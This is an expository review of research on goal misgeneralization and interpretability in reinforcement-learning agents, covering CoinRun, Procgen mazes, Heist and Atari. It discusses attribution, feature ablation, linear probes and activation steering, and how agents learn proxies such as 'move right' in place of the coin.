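Armstrong and colleagues used a different method that needs no rewards from the new levels. Their algorithm compared frames from training with frames from 50 new levels in which the coin had moved, and it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person can choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. After this choice and a further 100,000 steps of training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two reward functions. The company behind the work keeps the algorithm private, so outsiders can't check how it arrives at the candidates. But the result fits the sum at $r = 0$, where the rewards are equally compatible with either goal and a single human choice is enough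 to decide between them.

### The actor goes right, the critic favours the wall

An agent that runs to the end of a level could be heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities with two experiments, one on the critic and one on the actor.

To study the critic, they collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared its value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also used the gradient of the critic's output to compute how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin stood out occasionally, and they caution that it might still be somewhat important to the estimate. The two results are compatible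 because a coin could raise the estimate in some frames and lower it in others, and an average over many images would hide both effects.

To test what the actor follows, the researchers made the end wall permeable. A policy that seeks the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor moved on. The actor's proxy is therefore "move right", while the critic's is something like "be at the wall".

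The actor can depart from the critic that trained it because the critic affects the actor only during training, through the advantages. The trained agent chooses its actions without using the value estimate. The character never got past the wall in training, so a low estimate on the far side could not discourage moving right. The actor can also do well in most frames with little more than a tendency to move right, because the camera keeps the character in the centre and hazards only require a detour. The critic, however, has to estimate how soon the reward will come, so it needs a feature that marks the end of the level. A wall that fills a large part of the frame marks it at least as well as a small coin.

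These experiments show that the policy does not follow the coin. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on how to define intention, reaches a related conclusion with a formal test of whether an agent would change its behaviour if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. The CoinRun agent trained with coins in a fixed place would not, so by this test it never intended to get the coin, even on the levels where it got one. An agent trained with coins in varied places does change its behaviour, so it passes the test.

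The network could still have some trace of the coin. The intention test and the permeable wall both concern behaviour, and the coin could affect activations that make little difference to the choice of action. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, argue that there is no such trace. They let a CoinRun agent trained with the coin in a fixed position hand over control to an expert agent trained with the coin in random positions. When they used uncertainty in the first agent's action probabilities to trigger the handover, it happened mostly at the far right wall and rarely when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. They suggest that the agent notices at the wall that the coin is missing. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended at about this point, so the agent had little practice at standing against the wall.

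Trinh and colleagues' main evidence comes from two helper networks that learned on the test levels when to call the expert. The helper that received the raw image called the expert on 11.4% of steps with a coin present and on none without. The other helper received only the activations of the first agent's penultimate layer. It called on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. This is reasonable but indirect evidence about one layer. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so calling for help near ledges already worked well, and using any faint information about the coin would have improved the second helper's performance little. A probe trained to find the coin would be a more direct test, and it could be applied to earlier layers too. In another CoinRun network, the coin did affect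 the value estimate.

### Cheese in a corner and keys that open nothing

In the maze game, position was again the proxy. When Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training and then moved it, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and varied the size of that region from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the agents did in mazes with the cheese anywhere. But they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers somewhat, since the corner by then was only a rough guide to where the cheese was. (Other researchers later examined one of these maze networks in detail.)

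CoinRun seems to require less variation in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original result and then spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level. This was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in a level at test time.

How the two games draw their pictures may explain the difference. The CoinRun camera follows the character, so a coin ten paces ahead looks much the same in the middle of a level as near its end. A network that has learned to approach coins in the last fifth of a level would need extra cues to treat earlier coins differently. The maze game shows the entire maze, so cheese near the corner always appears in the same part of the image, and the network can learn to respond to it there without learning to respond to it elsewhere. Nobody has tested this explanation, but centring the maze picture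 on the mouse would be an easy way to do so.

In Keys and Chests, the proxy was a different kind of object. The mouse collects keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and it was right to collect them all. In the test levels, the ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy partly because chances to pick up a key come more often than the reward. The critic is another reason, because a new key made another reward likely in training. A good estimate would therefore rise when the agent picked one up, and PPO would strengthen the actions that led to it.

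The game shows the keys that the mouse is carrying as small icons in the top right corner of the screen. The agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these icons, leaving the remaining chest closed. The mouse can't pick up an icon, so the agent was following the picture of an object rather than the object itself, as with the imagined coin painted onto the background. Its response to keys is also fairly general, since it extends to a part of the screen where no key in the maze ever appeared.

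### Yellow gem or red line

In all these experiments, the proxy was something other than the rewarded object's appearance. But an object has several visible features, and training may not show which one matters. In a further maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time ($n = 102$, excluding mazes where the only route to the gem led through the line). This suggests that the agent had learned the colour of its goal and not the shape.

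Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that in many of the tests the agent had no choice to make, because the line or the gem was missing from the image it received. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent, which leaves a square in the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line had vanished completely in about half, and the gem in only about 20%.

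The researchers built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours, in which both shapes remained visible. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 test mazes. Most strongly favoured a yellow gem over a red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. But when the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line.

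The explanation lies in how images encode colour. In the three numbers for each pixel, yellow is red plus green, so a network can find a yellow line on a black background through the red channel, the green channel or both, and reward doesn't favour any of these. The choice becomes important when the colours change:

| Objects in the maze | Agent that relies on the red channel | Agent that relies on the green channel |
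|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both are visible | Only the gem is visible |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem is visible | Both are visible |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line is visible | Only the green line is visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel may have learned to detect a line-like pattern in that channel and to ignore the other two. It will choose the yellow gem over a red line, which makes it seem to follow colour, but it may choose a green line over the yellow gem, which makes it seem to follow shape.

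With black backgrounds, the 100 newly trained agents split about evenly between the red and the green line, although many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that chose the green line over the red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about both shape and colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, where only one channel contains the goal. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, since the yellow line looks the same as the old goal in the red channel. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

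Differences between random seeds also make it risky to generalise from a few agents. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A researcher who trained five agents would almost certainly have missed this behaviour. A researcher who happened to study only that agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other 511.

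### Preferences built from features

In a more recent study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents from pixels to reach objects that combined one of four shapes with one of three colours, such as a red cross. Some agents had a single goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 276 different pairs in all, and counted which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared the shape of their training goal more than objects that shared its colour.

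This doesn't contradict the finding about colour channels, because Brown and Young used a different network and drew each maze square 16 pixels wide. They point out that convolutional networks trained to classify images also favour shape. They trained each agent from only one seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than their results for any single agent.

The choices were also surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this order, because the agents had learned to reach one goal and were never rewarded for choosing between two.

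Brown and Young predict the scores from an agent's training history by treating an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training raises these values until the goal object's total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trained on red crosses ends up with 2 for red and 2 for cross. If it then trains on red rings, red already supplies 2, so training adds only the missing 2, split equally between red and ring. Ring ends up with 1, whereas an agent trained on red rings from the start would give it 2. In the real agents too, features learned in the first stage kept their value, and a feature common to both goals held back the learning of new ones. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking".

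The model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to account for little of the variation. Another version, which allowed separate values for particular combinations of features, did worse. This is some evidence that these agents respond to a red cross's colour and shape separately, and little to their combination. However, the mazes may favour this result because every object in them is a simple combination of a shape and a colour.

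Nobody has fitted the model to CoinRun, but it could explain how an agent comes to value the coin less than its surroundings. In the simplest form of the model, features that always appear together share the value in proportion to the squares of their salience, meaning how readily the network learns each one. If being far to the right were three times as salient as the coin, position would get 90% of the value and the coin 10%. Such an agent would run past most coins but would still tend slightly to approach them. This is one possible reason why the agents of Langosco and colleagues missed fewer coins than the invisible-coin baseline.

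## Hazards and platforms: object detectors inside a CoinRun network

Agents that run past the coin still jump over saws, even in levels they have never seen, so something in their networks must detect where the saws are. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for it in a network they had trained with PPO on the original CoinRun, which paints the character's velocity into the corner of each frame. Training lasted about two billion steps, ten times the standard Procgen run, and used newly generated levels throughout. The network received one frame at a time, had no memory, and failed in fewer than 1% of levels. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the network's value estimate can be read as the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

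To make the network easy to study, the researchers cut a standard design from 12 convolutional layers to five and removed the connections that let information skip layers. With fewer layers, the features that people could recognise as objects were together in the third convolutional layer, whereas in the larger design they were spread over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to interpret.

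The third layer has 32 channels, each giving the response of one learned filter at every position in the frame. Given the filter sizes, each response depends on a patch of 24 × 24 pixels, which can include a coin and part of the wall beside it.

### From the value estimate to a list of objects

Hilton and colleagues used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations that contributed to it, to find out which of these responses matter. Let $a$ be the activations of the third layer and $F(a)$ the value estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. The simplest method multiplies each activation by the gradient of $F$, which measures how much a small change in that activation would change the estimate. This fails when an effect levels off. Suppose the estimate rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation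 is 2, a small change has no effect, so the method attributes nothing to it, even though the estimate would be 1 lower if the activation were 0.

Integrated gradients, the method the researchers chose, averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations:

$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own average gradient. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so it averages 0.5 and the activation's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, the actual estimate minus the one the network would give if the whole layer were at zero.

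Each attribution belongs to one channel at one position. In one example frame, the ten largest groupings of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total. To find patterns across frames, the researchers computed attributions for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a matrix $M$, with a row for every position in every frame and a column for every channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

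$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a recurring combination of channels, and $W$ gives the strength of each combination at each position. Because no entry is negative, the combinations cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers first put the positive and negative parts into separate rows. Most of the combinations were close to single channels.

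Hilton and colleagues labeled each combination by hand after looking at the image patches where it was strongest. With four combinations, they got one for saws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for "agent or enemy moving right". Saws usually lowered the value estimate and coins usually raised it. A finer division into 16, based on the activations themselves, also gave combinations for the left and right ends of platforms, the edges of boxes, steps, and short and long walls.

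Some of these categories are not ones a person would choose. The network has no single feature for enemies, and one feature responds to saws or platforms. When the character is running right at full speed, the coin feature also responds strongly to the square in the upper left corner that shows horizontal velocity. The network can use one channel for both purposes because the square never moves and, in training, coins never appear in the left half of the frame, since the character approaches the coin from the left and the level ends when it gets there.

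### Blinding the network to saws

Labels based on image patches are only guesses about what the network uses, so Hilton and colleagues tested two of them by editing the weights. If $v$ is the combination of channels for saws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They built $P$ into the weights of the following layer. Since $v$ was nearly a single channel, this was almost the same as disconnecting one channel out of 32. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

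| Network and game | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made deaths by saw about 34 times as common and left other kinds of failure almost unchanged, as expected from the labels. The second edit was a little less precise and also increased collisions with right-moving enemies. This may be because enemies can turn round, so an agent that fails to detect a left-moving enemy may collide with it after it has turned.

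The last row shows that the first edit removed only part of the agent's ability to avoid saws. Making the saws invisible raised saw failures by 31.8 percentage points, while removing the "saw" feature raised them by 12.4, about 39% as much. Repeating the edit increased that share to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting saws.

This is fairly good evidence for two of the four conditions. The feature follows saws across new layouts, as detection requires. It also lowers the critic's estimate and helps the actor avoid saws, so it serves more than one purpose, as the use condition requires. But deleting a feature shows only what happens without it. A stronger test would substitute the wrong content and see whether the agent acts on it. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a CoinRun agent with memory, describes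 such a test. Whenever the agent's internal state moved in the direction associated with saws, the researchers moved it in the direction associated with boxes instead. Boxes are safe to land on, and with this change the agent jumped onto saws much more often. The result is promising but not established, because the draft gives no figures.

### Mistakes that show what the detectors respond to

Hilton and colleagues also searched for moments when the critic's forecast was badly wrong, using the same advantage calculation that PPO uses in training. In one frame, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In another frame, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% because the character, drawn in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the saw feature. A real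 saw was also in view, but most of the drop came from the character. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

Some philosophers hold that a state counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent, and errors like these meet that requirement. They also show that the feature matches the object only loosely. A yellowish curve beside a wall was enough to activate the coin feature. Every coin in training was near a wall, so the wall may have been part of the pattern the feature detected.

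Some of the agent's deaths had a different cause. In one, an enemy passed in front of a saw and hid it while the character was in mid-air. The character drifted too far to the right, and the saw came back into view too late. The saw detector may have been working perfectly, but a network without memory has no information about an object while it is hidden. In another failure, the platform the character was about to land on moved below the bottom of the frame, and the character fell short.

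### Why the network could not draw a saw

Researchers who study image classifiers often use feature visualization, which starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. This can produce recognisable textures and parts of objects with classifiers trained on photographs, but with the CoinRun network it produced only featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first. Hilton and colleagues tried larger and smaller random shifts of the image during the process, a penalty on extreme colours and different targets, without noticeable improvement. Retraining the network with randomly generated sprites and with noisy images did not noticeably help either.

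Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. The game has only a handful of sprites, so an agent can identify them by small patterns, such as a few grey pixels in a certain arrangement. These shortcuts work on game frames but behave unpredictably on other images, and the visualization procedure searches all possible images. Attribution is concentrated in a few positions, which fits this explanation.

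If it is right, the saw detector probably doesn't meet the condition of separation from correlates for appearance. The feature responds to saws in new places, but it might not respond to a saw with a different outline or colour. Hilton and colleagues didn't test redrawn saws, so this remains a prediction.

### The diversity hypothesis

The third layer was the easiest to interpret. It works at the level of objects and their positions, which CoinRun's level generator randomises. The generator hardly varies the sprites, and the first layers seem to consist mostly of memorised colour patterns. It does not vary the rules of the game either, and the last layers contain mixtures of objects that are hard to interpret. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which states that a network's features at a given level of abstraction are usually interpretable if, and only if,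 the training data vary enough at that level.

The argument for the "only if" part is that a feature has to be general before people can understand it, and without diversity a network can memorise instead of learning general features. The "if" part is weaker because diversity alone isn't enough, since the feature must also matter for the task. The researchers claim only that the "if" part holds very often in practice.

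To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks at each of seven numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. For each network, two researchers independently judged whether eight features were interpretable, without being told the number of levels. A feature counted if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The averages were as follows:

| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
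|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All 14 networks solved over 99% of their own training levels, so a network's performance on those levels doesn't show whether its features are general. One network trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly over the level, as if it had memorised the number of steps to the end. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects, which can serve as landmarks when there are only 100 levels to remember.

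The researchers' judgements of the features were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They could also partly guess the number of training levels from how smooth the value curve was, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Even so, these problems can't easily explain a difference as large as that between 14% and 84%. Success on new levels also rose by 11 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 training levels with no increase in interpretable features, so some generalisation seems possible without them.

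These figures also limit what can be concluded from studies that train agents on few levels. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared attention maps for five kinds of CoinRun agent, but trained each on only 10 levels, far fewer than it took for recognisable object features to become common here.

### Two critics and one coin

In Hilton and colleagues' network, the coin usually raises the value estimate. In the network of Langosco and colleagues, a visible coin made no significant difference. The two studies differ in several ways:

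| | Hilton and colleagues | Langosco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Original CoinRun, with velocity squares | Procgen CoinRun, without them |
| Training | About 2 billion steps, new levels throughout | 200 million steps, 100,000 levels |
| Network | Five convolutional layers, no skip connections | Standard network with skip connections |
| Coin in training | At the end of the level | At the end of the level |
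| Test of the critic | Attribution within single frames | Average estimates for images with and without a coin |

The difference between the tests may matter most, because they answer different questions. Attribution shows how one network arrived at one estimate. Comparing images with and without a coin shows whether estimates are higher overall when a coin is present. Hilton and colleagues give an example of how attribution can mislead when two things always appear together. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both would give the same result in training, but attribution would make the coin look three times as important in the second network and would show the wall lowering the estimate.

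Langosco and colleagues had the same problem with their attribution maps, where saws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. They therefore looked only at the size of each pixel's influence and ignored its sign.

The coin's effect may also have been too small for their comparison to detect. When the background curve activated the coin feature in the other network, the estimate rose by only three percentage points, because it was already at 95% and had little room to rise. An agent near the end of a level will almost certainly finish it, so seeing the coin adds little to the estimate. A difference this small could easily be lost in an average over frames that differ in many other ways.

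The most informative comparison would use the same network for both tests, and the researchers who ran the moved-coin experiments did part of this. They ran Hilton and colleagues' published network in levels with randomly placed coins, and it ran past the coin just as their own did. So a network can have a coin feature that raises the critic's estimate in ordinary levels and still not go to the coin when it is moved. The researchers also repeated the attribution analysis on the altered levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and no single feature picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. Instead, coins appeared in several features, together with saws or coloured ground.

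Jacob Hilton, who led the original study, replied in a comment that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to reach the end of the level, not the coin. But he had reservations about the attribution analysis. The altered levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the velocity squares, so the frames were less familiar to the network than the team had realised. This could matter for the coin because the coin feature also responded to one of the missing squares. The team had also used the altered levels to choose which features to examine, so the method might have missed the coin feature if that feature had lost influence there, even though it was still present in the network. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on altered ones.

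He also pointed out that influence could be lost in two places. The early layers might respond less to a coin without its usual wall, or the later layers might make less use of the response. There are reasons to expect both. The early layers receive the coin together with its surroundings. The later layers combine responses from different parts of the frame, and in training they never received a coin response from the left half. A moved coin is in that half once the character has run past it, which could help explain why the agent that Armstrong and colleagues filmed kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

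### Saws that vary and coins that don't

Saws and coins may differ because the generator places saws in many positions and surroundings, so no other pattern in the frame reliably marks where a saw is. An agent whose network responded to a certain floor or background instead would soon run into a saw. The coin always appears in the same surroundings, so training does little to make the network distinguish the coin from them.

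Much of the evidence fits this explanation. When there are only 100 levels, saws often happen to appear with particular backgrounds, and the clear object features mostly disappear. The coin feature responded to a yellowish curve next to a wall, and it seems to have failed when the coins moved. The explanation also fits the finding in *Goal Misgeneralization* that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent follow coins everywhere.

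But it doesn't explain why the network has a coin feature at all, separate from its wall features. One possible reason is that levels contain other walls, while a coin appears only at the end, so the coin helps the critic tell the last wall from the others even though it never appears without a wall. Independent variation can't be sufficient either. Backgrounds vary too, and networks trained on many levels mostly ignore them, presumably because they don't affect reward. Saws both vary and kill, so the CoinRun results can't show how much each property contributes. The experiment with 100 to 100,000 levels doesn't separate the two, because it changed everything at once. To separate them, an experimenter could train agents in levels where saws always stand on red ground, then test them with saws on ordinary ground and with red ground alone.

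*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) gives some further evidence from two Procgen maze games. In one game, the network they examined had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. Its first layer responded to walls, paths and corners. In the next block of layers, several channels responded near the mouse, but none responded specifically to the cheese. Trim and Grayston suggest either that the network didn't need to look for the cheese because it was always in a similar place, or that the channels at this depth have too low a resolution to show it. They judged the channels by eye, which became impractical in deeper layers, so a cheese detector could exist in those layers.

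The other game is Heist, in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. A summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes a network with five convolutional layers modelled on Hilton and colleagues' design. The agent walked the same route through a T-shaped maze while the experimenters swapped the object at the end. If each object had its own channel, swapping the object should have changed which channels responded. In the last two convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, and their activity rose and fell in nearly the same pattern over the walk (average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93). Some channels in the first layer did single out one object, including five that identified blue keys with over 90% accuracy.

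A network can therefore register objects without separate detectors like those for saws, and such detectors may be only an early stage of processing. However, the result is harder to interpret because the keys had a fixed order in training. The next key to collect always corresponded to how much of the level was left, and activations in these layers rose each time the agent collected something. Adding a constant to every activation in the last convolutional layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, whereas it had taken the blue key first 93% of the time. The constant might have changed which key the network registered as its target or its representation of progress through the level. Training with the keys in random order would separate these possibilities.

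## Information in the network and information the policy uses

When an experimenter swaps the key at the end of a Heist maze for a different one, the network's activations change, so they carry some information about the key. But the agent's choices may not depend on that information. Researchers use probes to measure what information a layer contains, and change the activations to test whether the policy uses it.

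### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher lets the agent play, records the activations $g$ of one layer at each step, and looks up the correct answer in the game's state, for instance which column the coin is in. The probe has a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and it gives that answer the probability

$$p(k \mid g) = \frac{\exp(w_k^{T} g + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^{T} g + b_j)}$$

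Training the probe does not change the agent's weights. The probe is linear because each answer's score is a weighted sum of activations.

High probe accuracy proves little about what a network has learned, because the activations $g$ of a network without memory can't contain more information about a fact $z$ than the observation $o$ does: $I(g, z) \le I(o, z)$. A linear probe may even be able to read the fact directly from the image, without any trained network. For example, if a game shows only a piece of cheese on a black screen, always the same size, then the sum of each pixel's brightness multiplied by its column number is proportional to the cheese's horizontal position.

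A probe's score therefore needs a baseline. Training the same kind of probe on the raw input shows how much the network's processing adds. Training one on an untrained network of the same design shows how much information gets through random filters without any learning. Training one on shuffled labels checks the probe itself, since it can learn only which random label each training frame received. A score above chance on new frames then suggests that the test set contains near-copies of the training frames.

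### Probes on Atari agents

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built probing tasks from 22 Atari games. The console stores a game's state in 128 bytes of memory. The researchers used annotated program code to find which bytes held values such as the ball's position and the number of lives, so they had the correct answers for every frame without labelling any images. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000, with no duplicates between the two sets.

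They mainly wanted to compare methods that learn from images without reward, but they also probed PPO agents that had trained for 50 million steps. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect probe scores 1. The last column below is for a network trained directly on the correct answers, which gives a rough estimate of the best achievable score.

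| Game | Always guessing the commonest answer | Untrained network | PPO agent | Network trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The trained agents' activations gave worse results than those of an untrained network in 20 of the 22 games. Without this comparison, the trained agents' mean of 0.27 would have looked like modest evidence of learning, because it is well above chance. In Montezuma's Revenge, PPO never scored a point, and training without reward seems to have destroyed most of the information that the random filters preserved.

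Pong is harder to explain, because PPO agents with this much training win 21–0. An agent can hardly do that without information about the ball, so the score of 0.09 probably reflects a limit of the probe. The probe had to pick a byte's exact value from 256 possibilities, so an answer one pixel off counted as wrong. It also had to give positions on the screen, but an agent could manage with the ball's height relative to its own paddle. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

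A low probe score can also understate how much information a network preserves. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) trained Pong agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, so only the layers above them could learn. Two of three these agents won by more than 18 points on average, even though the game sometimes repeated their previous action at random, which makes memorised sequences unreliable. Two of three ordinary agents won by about 20.5. The random filters therefore preserved enough information about the ball to play well, although the linear probe on an untrained network scored only 0.10 in Pong. The comparison is loose, since Norton gave the agents four frames at a time and tested only a few of them, but it shows that later layers can extract information that a linear probe misses.

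### Changing the activations

In an activation intervention, the network processes an ordinary frame up to a certain layer, the experimenter alters some of the activations, and the remaining layers compute the action probabilities from the altered values. The experimenter can set an activation by hand, copy it from another frame or add a vector to it.

Removing the saw feature from the CoinRun network could only take information away, whereas an activation edit can also add false information. But any large enough disturbance will change what an agent does, so a fair test includes edits of similar size to random channels or in random directions. The size of the edit also matters because later layers may respond oddly to values that never occur in normal play.

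### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network received 64 × 64 colour images. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so its position varied more than it had for the agent that simply ran to the corner.

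The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the route to it split from the route to the corner. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese: the number of steps from the split to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. Straight-line distance should be irrelevant to an agent that has to walk around walls, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to have made the agent more likely to go to it.

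About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to places in the maze. By looking at these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, even when they moved it out of the training region. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from a different maze. At the point where the routes split, the agent's most likely action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

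A comparison with other channels weakens this result somewhat. The researchers averaged the change in the action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place in the other maze | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position was different. But 70% of their effect remained when its position was the same, so they probably carry other information too. The averages are small partly because they include many squares from which the agent would go the same way wherever the cheese was.

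The researchers also tried to send the agent to places of their choice. They removed the cheese from the maze and set a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations in the layer, to a high value at the position they wanted. The agent often went to that part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path from the start to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $t$ actions along it:

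$$P_{path} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

On 13 × 13 mazes, the average per-step probability over all reachable squares was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. These figures are not the share of attempts that succeeded. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk the path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. It would arrive more often than that, because it can take a wrong step and come back.

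Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has further mechanisms for finding cheese outside the 11 channels. That is plausible, but the edits were also crude imitations. Real cheese produces a pattern of activity across the channels, while the edit raised one point in each by an amount the researchers had tuned by hand. This difference could explain part of the gap. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, so the agent's old preference for the corner still influenced it.

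In another experiment, the researchers took the whole layer's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted those for the same maze without cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved just as if the cheese were hidden. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, as one would expect if the vector encodes a place. Adding the vector to the activations, however, didn't make the agent seek cheese more. This may be because the vector encodes the presence of cheese at a certain place, which the activations already included, and not how much the agent should want it.

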